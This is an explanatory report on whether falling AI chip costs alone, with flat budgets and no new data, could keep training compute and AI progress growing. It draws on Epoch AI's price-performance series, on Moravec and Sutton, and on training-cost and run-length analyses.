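# Can better hardware alone sustain AI progress without more investment and data?

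## What "hardware alone" means

An AI model is a large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of example data. Training runs on specialized AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the average performance per dollar spent on these chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

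Some forecasters conclude from such a figure that AI will keep improving even if companies stop raising their spending and find no new data. That conclusion depends heavily on what "hardware" covers.

### Better chips and more chips

People use "hardware scaling" to mean either better chips, which provide more computing per dollar than last year's, or more chips, which a developer must spend more money to buy or rent.

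Charts of AI's growing use of computing combine the effects of better hardware and higher spending. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of well-known AI results, found that the computation used for the largest of them had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2012. Custom hardware that did more operations for a given price explained part of this growth, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI's dashboard also lists longer training runs as a source of growth. These count as spending, because using a chip for twice as long costs about twice as much.

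"Hardware alone" means that price-performance, the amount of computing per dollar of chip price, keeps improving while yearly spending on computing and the stock of training data stay constant. This definition leaves open whether researchers also find better methods, so a forecast that relies on them should list them as a separate input.

### The compute identity

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. It is a quantity, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One equation connects training compute to money:

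training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

For a rented chip, the second factor breaks down further:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600 ÷ price of one chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, it falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and results from other chips, and because some work does not divide evenly among them. The guide suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, though it also cites large training runs from around 2021 that reached 40% to 60%.

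Nvidia's H100, for example, is a widely used AI chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Epoch AI, in an estimate of OpenAI's spending, put the going rental rate at about $2 per chip-hour. At a utilization of 0.4, a dollar buys 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2, or about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25. Using the peak speed without adjusting for utilization would make these figures two and a half times too high.

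Utilization can also distort a trend. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 gives a third more compute for the same money, but that is a one-time gain, and utilization can't exceed 1. Utilization can also fall. Epoch AI points out that memory speed has improved more slowly than processing speed, so a new chip with twice the peak speed may deliver less than twice the useful work.

Because the identity is a product, yearly growth factors multiply. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying them gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the dashboard lists separately. These figures cover different periods, so the match is only a rough check. Adding the percentage increases (250% and 49%) would instead give a factor of about 4, an error that compounds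 quickly over several years.

### Flat, falling and proportional budgets

"No more investment" can describe several budgets. A flat budget keeps yearly spending constant after inflation. A falling budget cancels some or all of the gain from better chips. A budget fixed as a share of the economy grows with the economy. The table applies the identity to each, assuming FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year.

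| Budget | Spending, yearly factor | Compute, yearly factor | Compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.00 | 1.50 | 58 times |
| Fixed share of an economy growing 3% a year | 1.03 | 1.55 | 77 times |
| Falling by 20% a year | 0.80 | 1.20 | 6 times |
| Falling by a third a year | 0.67 | 1.00 | no change |

Investment held at a fixed share of the economy still grows as the economy grows, but over a decade this changes the result by only about a third, far less than a falling budget would.

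Moravec (1998), one of the best-known advocates of hardware as the driver of AI, described a historical case of the falling budget in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He called it the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew 100,000-fold, yet the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the 1960s, AI laboratories got a good fraction of 1 MIPS from machines that cost a few million dollars. They got 1 MIPS from a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s, a $10,000 workstation later in the decade, and a $1,000 personal computer by 1990. Research groups multiplied and spent less on each machine, so the gain from cheaper computing went into lower prices. After 1990, the price of an AI researcher's computer stopped falling, and its power rose to 500 MIPS by 1998.

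The freeze did not affect everyone. In OpenAI's analysis of the years from 1959 to 2012, the compute used in selected results doubled about every two years, and booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend. The two accounts differ partly because Moravec looked at the machines that ordinary researchers had, while OpenAI looked at a small set of notable learning systems, with estimates good only to an order of magnitude. A forecast that assumes a flat budget needs to specify whose budget is flat, since a field's total spending can hold steady while the leading project's share grows or shrinks.

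### The case for hardware as the driver

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI programs tend to improve at the rate researchers get access to faster machines. His first evidence was computer vision, where programs running at 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) could track a white line, those at 10 MIPS could follow complex gray patches, and those at 100 MIPS could follow a road. He estimated that a robot vision program would need about 1,000 MIPS to match the human retina's detection of edges and motion. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He then extrapolated the price of computing to predict that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

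In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and other commentators, Moravec turned this intuition into a small forecasting model with a flat budget. A thousand researchers cost $100,000 each a year, and so do their computers, for a constant total of $200 million. A computer delivers 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs 100 million, and the price of computing halves every year. A millionfold gain takes about twenty halvings, so human-level AI arrives in year 20 with no increase in spending. If the funder dismisses half of the researchers and spends their share on computers, it arrives one year earlier. With ten researchers, each on a $10 million machine, it arrives in year 14, although Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error.

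Extra money matters little in this model because chips improve so fast. Doubling the computing budget brings the goal forward only by the time it takes the price of computing to halve, which Moravec set at one year. At the 49% yearly gain on Epoch AI's dashboard, the same millionfold improvement would take about 35 years, and doubling the budget would save 1.7 years. A forecast therefore depends more on spending when chips improve more slowly.

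Two decades later Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gave the argument its most quoted form in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes hand-coded expertise one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computing power becomes available in a little more time than a typical project takes. Hand-coded systems level off, while search and learning continue to improve. His examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

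Sutton's history is good evidence about which methods to pursue, but weaker evidence that better hardware alone can sustain progress, because he took the growth in computation as given and did not ask who paid for it. Moravec named chess as the major visible exception to the big freeze, because the game's prestige led IBM, Cray and other companies to lend their best machines. Chess programs therefore benefited from sponsorship as well as falling prices. Data mattered too, as Sutton credited progress in speech recognition partly to "huge training sets". Go fits the hardware case better, since a program that learns by playing against itself uses computation to produce its own training data.

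### Necessary but not sufficient

Few researchers now deny that AI needs a great deal of computing, but some once did. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The more common objection today is that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, because even with enough computing, progress may stall for lack of data or a workable method.

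Hanson raised a version of this in 1998. He noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress came from fields such as chess and image analysis, which many AI researchers had avoided because they saw them as limited by computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on such problems to follow processor speed. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in an extreme case, such as a few researchers suddenly receiving enormous computing power. But he still thought that computer power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

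AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, shows what the objection means in practice. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes their entry in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. (The winning entry averaged seven networks; a single network's error rate was 18.2%.) Training one network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which were made for video games and priced at about $500 each. OpenAI estimates that this took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP (2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × a utilization of 0.33). Counting the network's operations directly gives nearly the same number.

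The hardware was necessary. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that networks of this type had required too much computation to apply to high-resolution images on a large scale, and that the cards' memory and the training time the researchers would tolerate limited the network's size. But programmable graphics cards had been on sale for years. Hinton's students at the University of Toronto were beginning to train neural networks on them by the late 2000s, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*. Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for such networks and used it to train on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images, according to the museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

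One change was the size of the datasets. Until shortly before, sets of labelled images had usually held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet held over 15 million, which paid workers had labelled by hand through an online marketplace, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them for training. Even that was barely enough for the network, which had 60 million adjustable numbers and tended to overfit, that is, to memorize its training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. The team countered this by cropping and mirroring the pictures to make more examples, and by randomly switching off half of the units in some layers during training. They wrote that without the extra examples they would have had to use much smaller networks, and a faster card would not have removed that limit.

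Better methods also substituted for hardware. A simpler formula for each unit's output let a small test network reach a set error level six times faster than the traditional formula. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that further improvements in method after 2012 cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, while Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

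AlexNet is weak evidence about the other half of the claim, the flat budget, because it needed so little money. If the cards lasted three years, one training run used up about $5 of their purchase price, and a team that wanted ten times the compute could have found the money. Epoch AI has tentatively suggested that AI experiments were small relative to the available computing until about 2018, and that growth slowed once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. AlexNet used about one twenty-thousandth of that. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, some 40 million times as much as AlexNet. At that scale the budget can be the limit, and we can't tell from AlexNet how much progress would remain if the budget stopped growing.

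To test the claim, a forecaster can first measure how fast computing gets cheaper and compare that rate with the growth of training compute, then examine how investment and chip supply are linked and how long spending can keep rising. The forecaster can then project compute on a flat budget, check whether data keeps up, and estimate how much AI progress would slow.

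## Measuring how fast computing gets cheaper

Companies buy many kinds of AI chips at very different prices, so no single price list shows how fast computing is getting cheaper. Anyone who builds a price-performance series has to choose which chips to include, how to rate their speed, which prices to use and how to average the results. Reasonable choices can produce growth rates that differ by a factor of two.

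The falling price of AI services can't replace such a series, because it reflects better algorithms and economic forces as well as better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A hardware gain of 49% a year would explain only about a sixth to a quarter of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

### Epoch AI's formula

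The 49% figure comes from a series covering 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spending on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the chips. The result is an average that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

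The figures for units sold are estimates. They include chips that data centers have not yet switched on, so the series measures what buyers got for their money in a quarter rather than the computing power in use.

**Performance** is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which is called Total Processing Performance. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1.6 × 10^16 either way. Without the multiplication, a chip's performance would appear to double whenever its maker quoted the speed for numbers with half as many bits. The measure also misses some real gains. A developer who learns to train a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gets twice as many operations per dollar, but the series stays the same.

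**Price** is one representative purchase price for the chip or module, without the rest of the server. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI estimates what customers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. For Google and Amazon, which mostly use their own chips or rent them out, it estimates what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI then uses the consumer price index to convert spending to constant 2025 dollars. Without this inflation adjustment, the growth rate would be 45%.

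The last quarter of 2025 is an example of how the average works. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar is relative to that of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Chip | Spending, $ billion | Performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
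| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

The average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 (139.8 / 60.12). It bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, up from 5.6 × 10^11 in the first quarter of 2023.

### One chip generation in three years

In an exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters, price-performance grows about 49% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI refitted the trend to random resamples of the data and got a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the annual growth rate.

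Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. By then most buyers had switched, and the average rose only 2% to 3% between the last two quarters of the series.

The series therefore contains one complete change of chip generation. A forecaster would have projected 6% a year using only the data up to mid-2024, but about 100% using only the data from then on. Estimates from the full series also depend on the method, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

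The price of the H100 matters too, because the chip dominated spending in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI lists its price as falling in steps from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, this price drop makes the same chip 25% more cost-effective by the end of the series. A January 2026 version of Epoch AI's chip-sales data instead lists the H100 at $25,000 in every quarter. Using that price makes the early chips look like better value and lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 42%.

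### Sale price or production cost

In the table, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of that lead may come from Nvidia's price including a relatively high profit margin, while Google's is close to the cost of having the chip made. If Google sold the TPU v6e at 2.5 times that cost, the two chips would offer about the same performance per dollar.

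Mixing the two kinds of price can also distort the trend. If Google bought a larger share of all AI chips, the average would rise even if no chip improved. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 have had only a small effect so far. They made up 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by 6%.

A forecast should use the price that the AI developer in question pays for hardware. Google pays close to procurement cost, companies that buy from Nvidia pay the sale price, and companies that rent chips pay the rental rate, which also depends on supply and demand. Nvidia could raise price-performance by accepting a lower margin, but those gains would end once the margin reached zero.

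### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison over a longer period gives nearly the same growth rate. Nvidia launched the P100 in 2016 and began shipping the GB300 in volume in 2025. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at launch and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

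Performance per dollar grew by a factor of 37 in nine years, or about 49% a year. The price per chip rose by about 21% a year and performance per chip by about 80%. The close match with the recent series is partly luck, since the comparison uses just two chips. If they were ten years apart, the same factor of 37 would mean 43% a year.

Older forecasts often used an estimate of about 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The period they covered can't be the only reason for the difference, because the P100 comparison also goes back to 2016. How the estimates treat number formats probably explains more of it. The electronics site ALLPCB summarizes an older hardware study in which computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, or about 35% a year, without adjusting for price. The study reported the gain from lower precision separately, estimating that tensor cores, circuits built to multiply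 blocks of numbers, processed 16-bit numbers about ten times as fast as ordinary circuits processed 32-bit ones.

This tenfold gain is fivefold in Total Processing Performance, because the numbers are half as long. Over nine years, that adds about 20% a year. Since 1.30 × 1.20 is 1.56, this change alone could explain more than the whole gap between the older estimate and the P100 comparison.

Tensor cores can't explain the fast growth since 2023, because Nvidia's chips had them throughout that period. Timing matters more, because the series follows purchases and happens to cover the switch to Blackwell, while a trend fitted to many chips by release date would smooth out such jumps.

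For forecasts longer than one chip generation, a range of 30% to 49% annual growth in performance per dollar is more defensible than either figure alone. Over ten years, it would grow 14-fold at 30% a year and 54-fold at 49%. The arrival of tensor cores was a one-time gain, which is a reason to give the lower half of the range more weight in long forecasts.

### Where the gains come from

For decades, computers got faster mainly because ordinary processors did. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a 2018 lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson described the end of that trend. Processor speed on a single stream of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year by 2018. Hennessy and Patterson proposed chips specialized for one kind of work. Their main example, Google's first TPU, ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80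 times the energy efficiency of an ordinary processor.

Chip makers specialize chips for AI by replacing circuits that AI doesn't need with multiplication units. They can't repeat most of this gain once those units take up most of the chip.

Chips can also process more numbers each second when the numbers are shorter, because shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and less memory traffic. AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4. Only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit, and each one makes it harder to keep a model accurate. Total Processing Performance mostly leaves out this gain, so a developer who switches to a shorter format may gain more than the 49% series shows, but can do this only a few more times.

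Manufacturers can also put more silicon into one package. This makes each chip faster, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon, so performance per dollar rises much less than performance per chip.

Denser transistors lower the cost of computing only if the price of a silicon wafer rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. If a new manufacturing process fits 60% more transistors on a wafer that costs 50% more, the cost per transistor falls by only 6%. Epoch AI's series doesn't separate cheaper transistors from other improvements, so it can't show how much of the 49% came from cheaper transistors or whether their contribution is shrinking.

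The evidence is better on what cheaper transistors could still save. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory mounted beside the processor, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Even if processor silicon made up all the rest, halving its cost would cut the total component cost by less than 19%.

In the study that ALLPCB summarizes, memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) each took about four years to double, compared with 2.3 years for computing speed. Recent chips have improved faster on both memory measures, but by adding more memory, which is expensive. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth for the H100, and 180 GB and 8 TB/s for the newer B200.

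### A different yardstick

Slow memory is an especially common problem in inference, the running of a trained model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps. According to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("The total power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"), the index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier material already in memory, and that the model processes about 1,000 new ones.

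The measured improvement depends heavily on the metric. A GB300's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 2.5 times that of an H100, but its capacity on the index is about 25 times as large, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Part of the gain comes from connecting the chips in groups of 72. On the index, nearly identical chips connected in groups of eight have only about half as much capacity each.

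Memory explains another part. The index rates the GB300 at only 8 times an H200, so it must rate the H200 at about three times an H100. Yet Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* notes that the H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100, but more and faster memory. On one widely used language model, the H200 delivered up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput.

These ratios are per chip. If a GB300 cost twice as much as an H100, a 25-fold gain per chip would be a 12.5-fold gain per dollar. The index calculation also ignores how well software uses the hardware. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

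Measured results can differ even more. NVIDIA describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many coding agents a system can serve while keeping each above a set speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the ratio was 24. The speed requirement may exaggerate the gap, because an older chip that barely meets it can serve very few agents.

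Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the AI chips sold to date. Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, so neither measures price-performance. The change of chip generation probably made the gap between the two growth rates unusually wide. The index predicts a gain per chip of only 2.2-fold from the GB300 to its successor, the VR200, compared with 8-fold from the H200 to the GB300.

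Peak speed, adjusted for utilization, is the better starting point for forecasting training compute, which counts arithmetic operations. The index suits forecasts of how many AI systems companies can run. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where training includes inference because the model generates many attempts at a task.

### The rest of the data center

Chips also need servers, buildings, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of power capacity costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Chips make up less than that, since a server contains other parts.

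The full cost of computing can fall considerably more slowly than the cost of servers if other costs don't fall too. Suppose servers make up 60% of the total cost at the start, and each dollar spent on them buys 49% more computing every year, while the other costs per unit of computing stay the same. After one year, the total cost per unit is 0.60 ÷ 1.49 + 0.40, or about 0.80 of its starting value. A dollar then buys 25% more computing, and after five years it buys 2.1 times as much. If every cost fell as fast as the server cost, a dollar would buy 49% more after one year and 7.3 times as much after five.

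The true figure should lie between these two, because newer chips do more work per watt, so each unit of computing needs less power, cooling and building space. If each dollar spent on those other needs supported 20% more computing each year, the total gain in the first year would be about 36%. A forecaster who applies the full 49% to a whole data-center budget assumes that power and buildings get cheaper per unit of computing as fast as chips do.

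## Comparing cheaper chips with the growth of training compute

Chip performance per dollar has grown more slowly than training compute. According to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It doubles every 5.2 months, while chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and doubles every 1.7 years. A developer who relied on cheaper chips alone would need about four years to match one year of growth at the frontier. Developers have made up the difference by spending more, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year.

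### Dividing the growth into shares

The cost and price-performance factors, 3.5 and 1.49, multiply to about 5.2. Logarithms turn this product into a sum that a forecaster can divide:

ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

Cheaper chips explain 0.40 ÷ 1.65, or 24% of the growth, and higher spending explains the other 76%.

Epoch AI estimates that the trend in training compute among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter of that growth is a factor of 10 and the other three quarters is a factor of 1,000. If chips improved at the same rate throughout and budgets had stayed flat from 2020, the largest training runs would now be about 10 times as large as they were then, or a thousandth of their actual size.

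The fivefold growth rate is better supported than the 3.5. Epoch AI gives the fivefold rate a 90% interval of 4 to 6, but the dashboard lists neither an interval nor a method for the 3.5. Company accounts offer an indirect check. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 3.5 lies between the two companies' growth rates, although their spending also covers experiments and serving customers.

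Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI's spending tripled each year over the same period, a dollar bought about a third more computing each year than the year before, and cheaper computing accounts for roughly 21% of the growth.

### What a training run costs

An earlier cost study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower growth. It examined 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute at the time of its release. The cost of training such a model rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

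Their preferred measure is amortized cost. Chips outlast the training run, so the method charges the run only for the value they lose while it lasts. The researchers assumed that this value falls as fast as newer chips improve, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. At that rate a chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. The formula is:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

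Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10. Electricity is an additional cost.

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips at $20,000 each. Servers and networking roughly double the price, by the study's estimates, so the whole cluster costs about $400 million. A 90-day run on the cluster takes 21.6 million chip-hours and has an amortized cost of about $32 million, or 8% of the purchase price. The share was even smaller for GPT-4. Cottier and his colleagues estimated that its amortized cost was $40 million, including energy, and that its hardware cost $800 million to acquire.

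Amortized cost is the right figure for the economics of a single run. Acquisition cost is the money a developer needs before the run can start, so it also matters to a company that buys its own chips on a flat budget.

The study's second method multiplies chip-hours by historical cloud rental prices. It gives costs about twice as high on average, but nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. The researchers expect public rental prices to overstate the cost of frontier models, because most developers of these models own their hardware or negotiate private deals. Overestimating costs by the same factor every year doesn't change the growth rate. A forecaster can therefore use either method to measure a trend, but should not mix them. Comparing an amortized cost from one year with a rental cost from five years later would add a false 15% a year to the growth rate.

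Both methods cover only the computing for the final run. For four models examined more closely, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost. They also assumed that all of development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. A laboratory with a flat total budget could therefore still enlarge its final run by cutting staff or experiments, but there is a limit to how much it could cut.

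The slower cost growth implies a larger role for hardware in the rise in compute. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Dividing that by the 2.4-fold annual growth in cost gives a gain of 75% a year in compute per dollar, which would make hardware's share of the growth in compute 39%. That gain is well above the 30% to 49% a year that price-performance studies support, so something else probably contributed. One possible contributor is the move to shorter number formats, which raises FLOP per dollar but not bit-adjusted price-performance.

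Google's chips could also explain the difference, because the researchers had to estimate what its TPUs cost. When they left out models trained on TPUs, cost growth rose to about threefold a year. At that rate, the implied gain in compute per dollar falls to 40% and hardware's share to 23%, close to the result from the dashboard. These shares are rough because the periods don't match exactly, but they suggest that including or excluding one company's chips can matter as much as choosing between amortized and rental costs.

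### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

A second way to break down the growth uses physical quantities instead of money. The compute of a training run is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the training time, adjusted for utilization. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these three factors for models released since 2018. The sample includes only models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and excludes models fine-tuned from existing ones.

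| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

The shares come from the same logarithmic calculation and add up to 101% because of rounding.

Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI found by fitting a trend to training compute directly. The gap is mainly due to missing data. Developers may disclose the number of chips for one model and the training time for another, so each trend rests on a different set of models. Among models with all three quantities available, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. Utilization may also contribute a little, since it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with estimates. That would explain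 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left utilization out because it considered the sample too small.

Speed per chip has nearly the same share here (27%) as cheaper chips had in the first calculation (24%), but it doesn't account for price. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs 1.5 times as much, speed per chip rises by 100% but speed per dollar by only 33%, and the rest of the gain comes from higher spending. A forecaster who treats all growth in chip speed as free will overstate what a flat budget can buy.

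The samples also differ. The 1.41 figure for speed per chip covers chips used in completed training runs, including some that were already several years old, while the 1.49 figure for speed per dollar covers new purchases and adjusts for numerical precision. These differences explain how speed per dollar can appear to grow faster than speed per chip even though chips have become more expensive.

Longer training runs cost more, even if the developer owns the chips, because the chips depreciate more during the run and the developer can't use them for anything else in the meantime. More chips and longer training, which together explain 73% of the growth in training compute, therefore both add to the cost of a run.

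Larger training runs do not always require new spending by the company. A laboratory can double the length of its largest run on the chips it already has if it postpones experiments or serves fewer customers. Epoch AI makes a related point about construction delays, which could slow the growth of a laboratory's total computing stock while its individual training runs keep growing fivefold a year. The largest run can thus grow faster than the budget for a while by using a larger share of the chips.

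### The limit on run length

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. A developer has a fixed budget and wants to finish by a set date. Waiting a little longer before buying chips gets more computing per dollar, but leaves less time to use it. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g* and the run lasts *L* years, the compute by the deadline is proportional to:

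*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. With a shorter run, the extra training time from starting earlier would outweigh the loss in chip quality, while a longer run would do better to start later, because the better chips would more than make up for the lost time.

The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. It was 0.28 under the 2022 hardware estimates, so hardware alone would have allowed runs of up to 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten the limit because a run usually keeps the methods it started with. Adding the algorithmic progress that the researchers assumed at the time reduced the limit to 1.2 years.

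Epoch AI later updated both inputs, assuming that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The combined rate is then 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, whose progress could be from twofold to sixfold a year. Using the 49% series instead would shorten the limit only slightly, to 8.0 months.

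Rising budgets can shorten the limit further if a developer has to buy every chip before the run begins, because a developer who waits will have more money to spend as well as better chips to buy. Epoch AI left this effect out of the update because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run with some engineering effort.

The limit is soft. With the updated rates, and after adjusting for better algorithms, a 12-month run achieves only about 6% less by the deadline than an 8.6-month run, and an 18-month run achieves 30% less.

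The formula also simplifies developers' decisions. It assumes smooth progress, but new chips arrive in generations, so a developer who delays a run by two months often gets no better chip. It also counts the chips' full purchase price against one run, though they remain useful afterwards. Sevilla and his colleagues acknowledged that the model does not fit developers who rent a small part of a provider's chips, who would do best to wait and then use many chips briefly. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular run will last, but it is more convincing as a reason not to expect runs of several years while algorithms keep improving quickly.

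Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to the same update. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, but the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

When training time stops growing, compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4) instead of 5-fold if the other factors continue as before. Over three years, it would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could keep up the old pace by using more chips at once, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several clusters. The number of chips per run would then have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, instead of the 1.69-fold in the physical breakdown.

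Using more chips for less time need not raise the amortized or rental cost of a training run, since 2,000 chips for one month provide as many chip-hours as 1,000 chips for two months. But a developer who buys the chips has to pay for twice as many before the run starts. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute therefore requires up-front spending to grow faster, unless the developer can take the extra chips from other work. A developer on a flat budget also can no longer enlarge its biggest run by using the same chips for longer.

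### Missing estimates since early 2025

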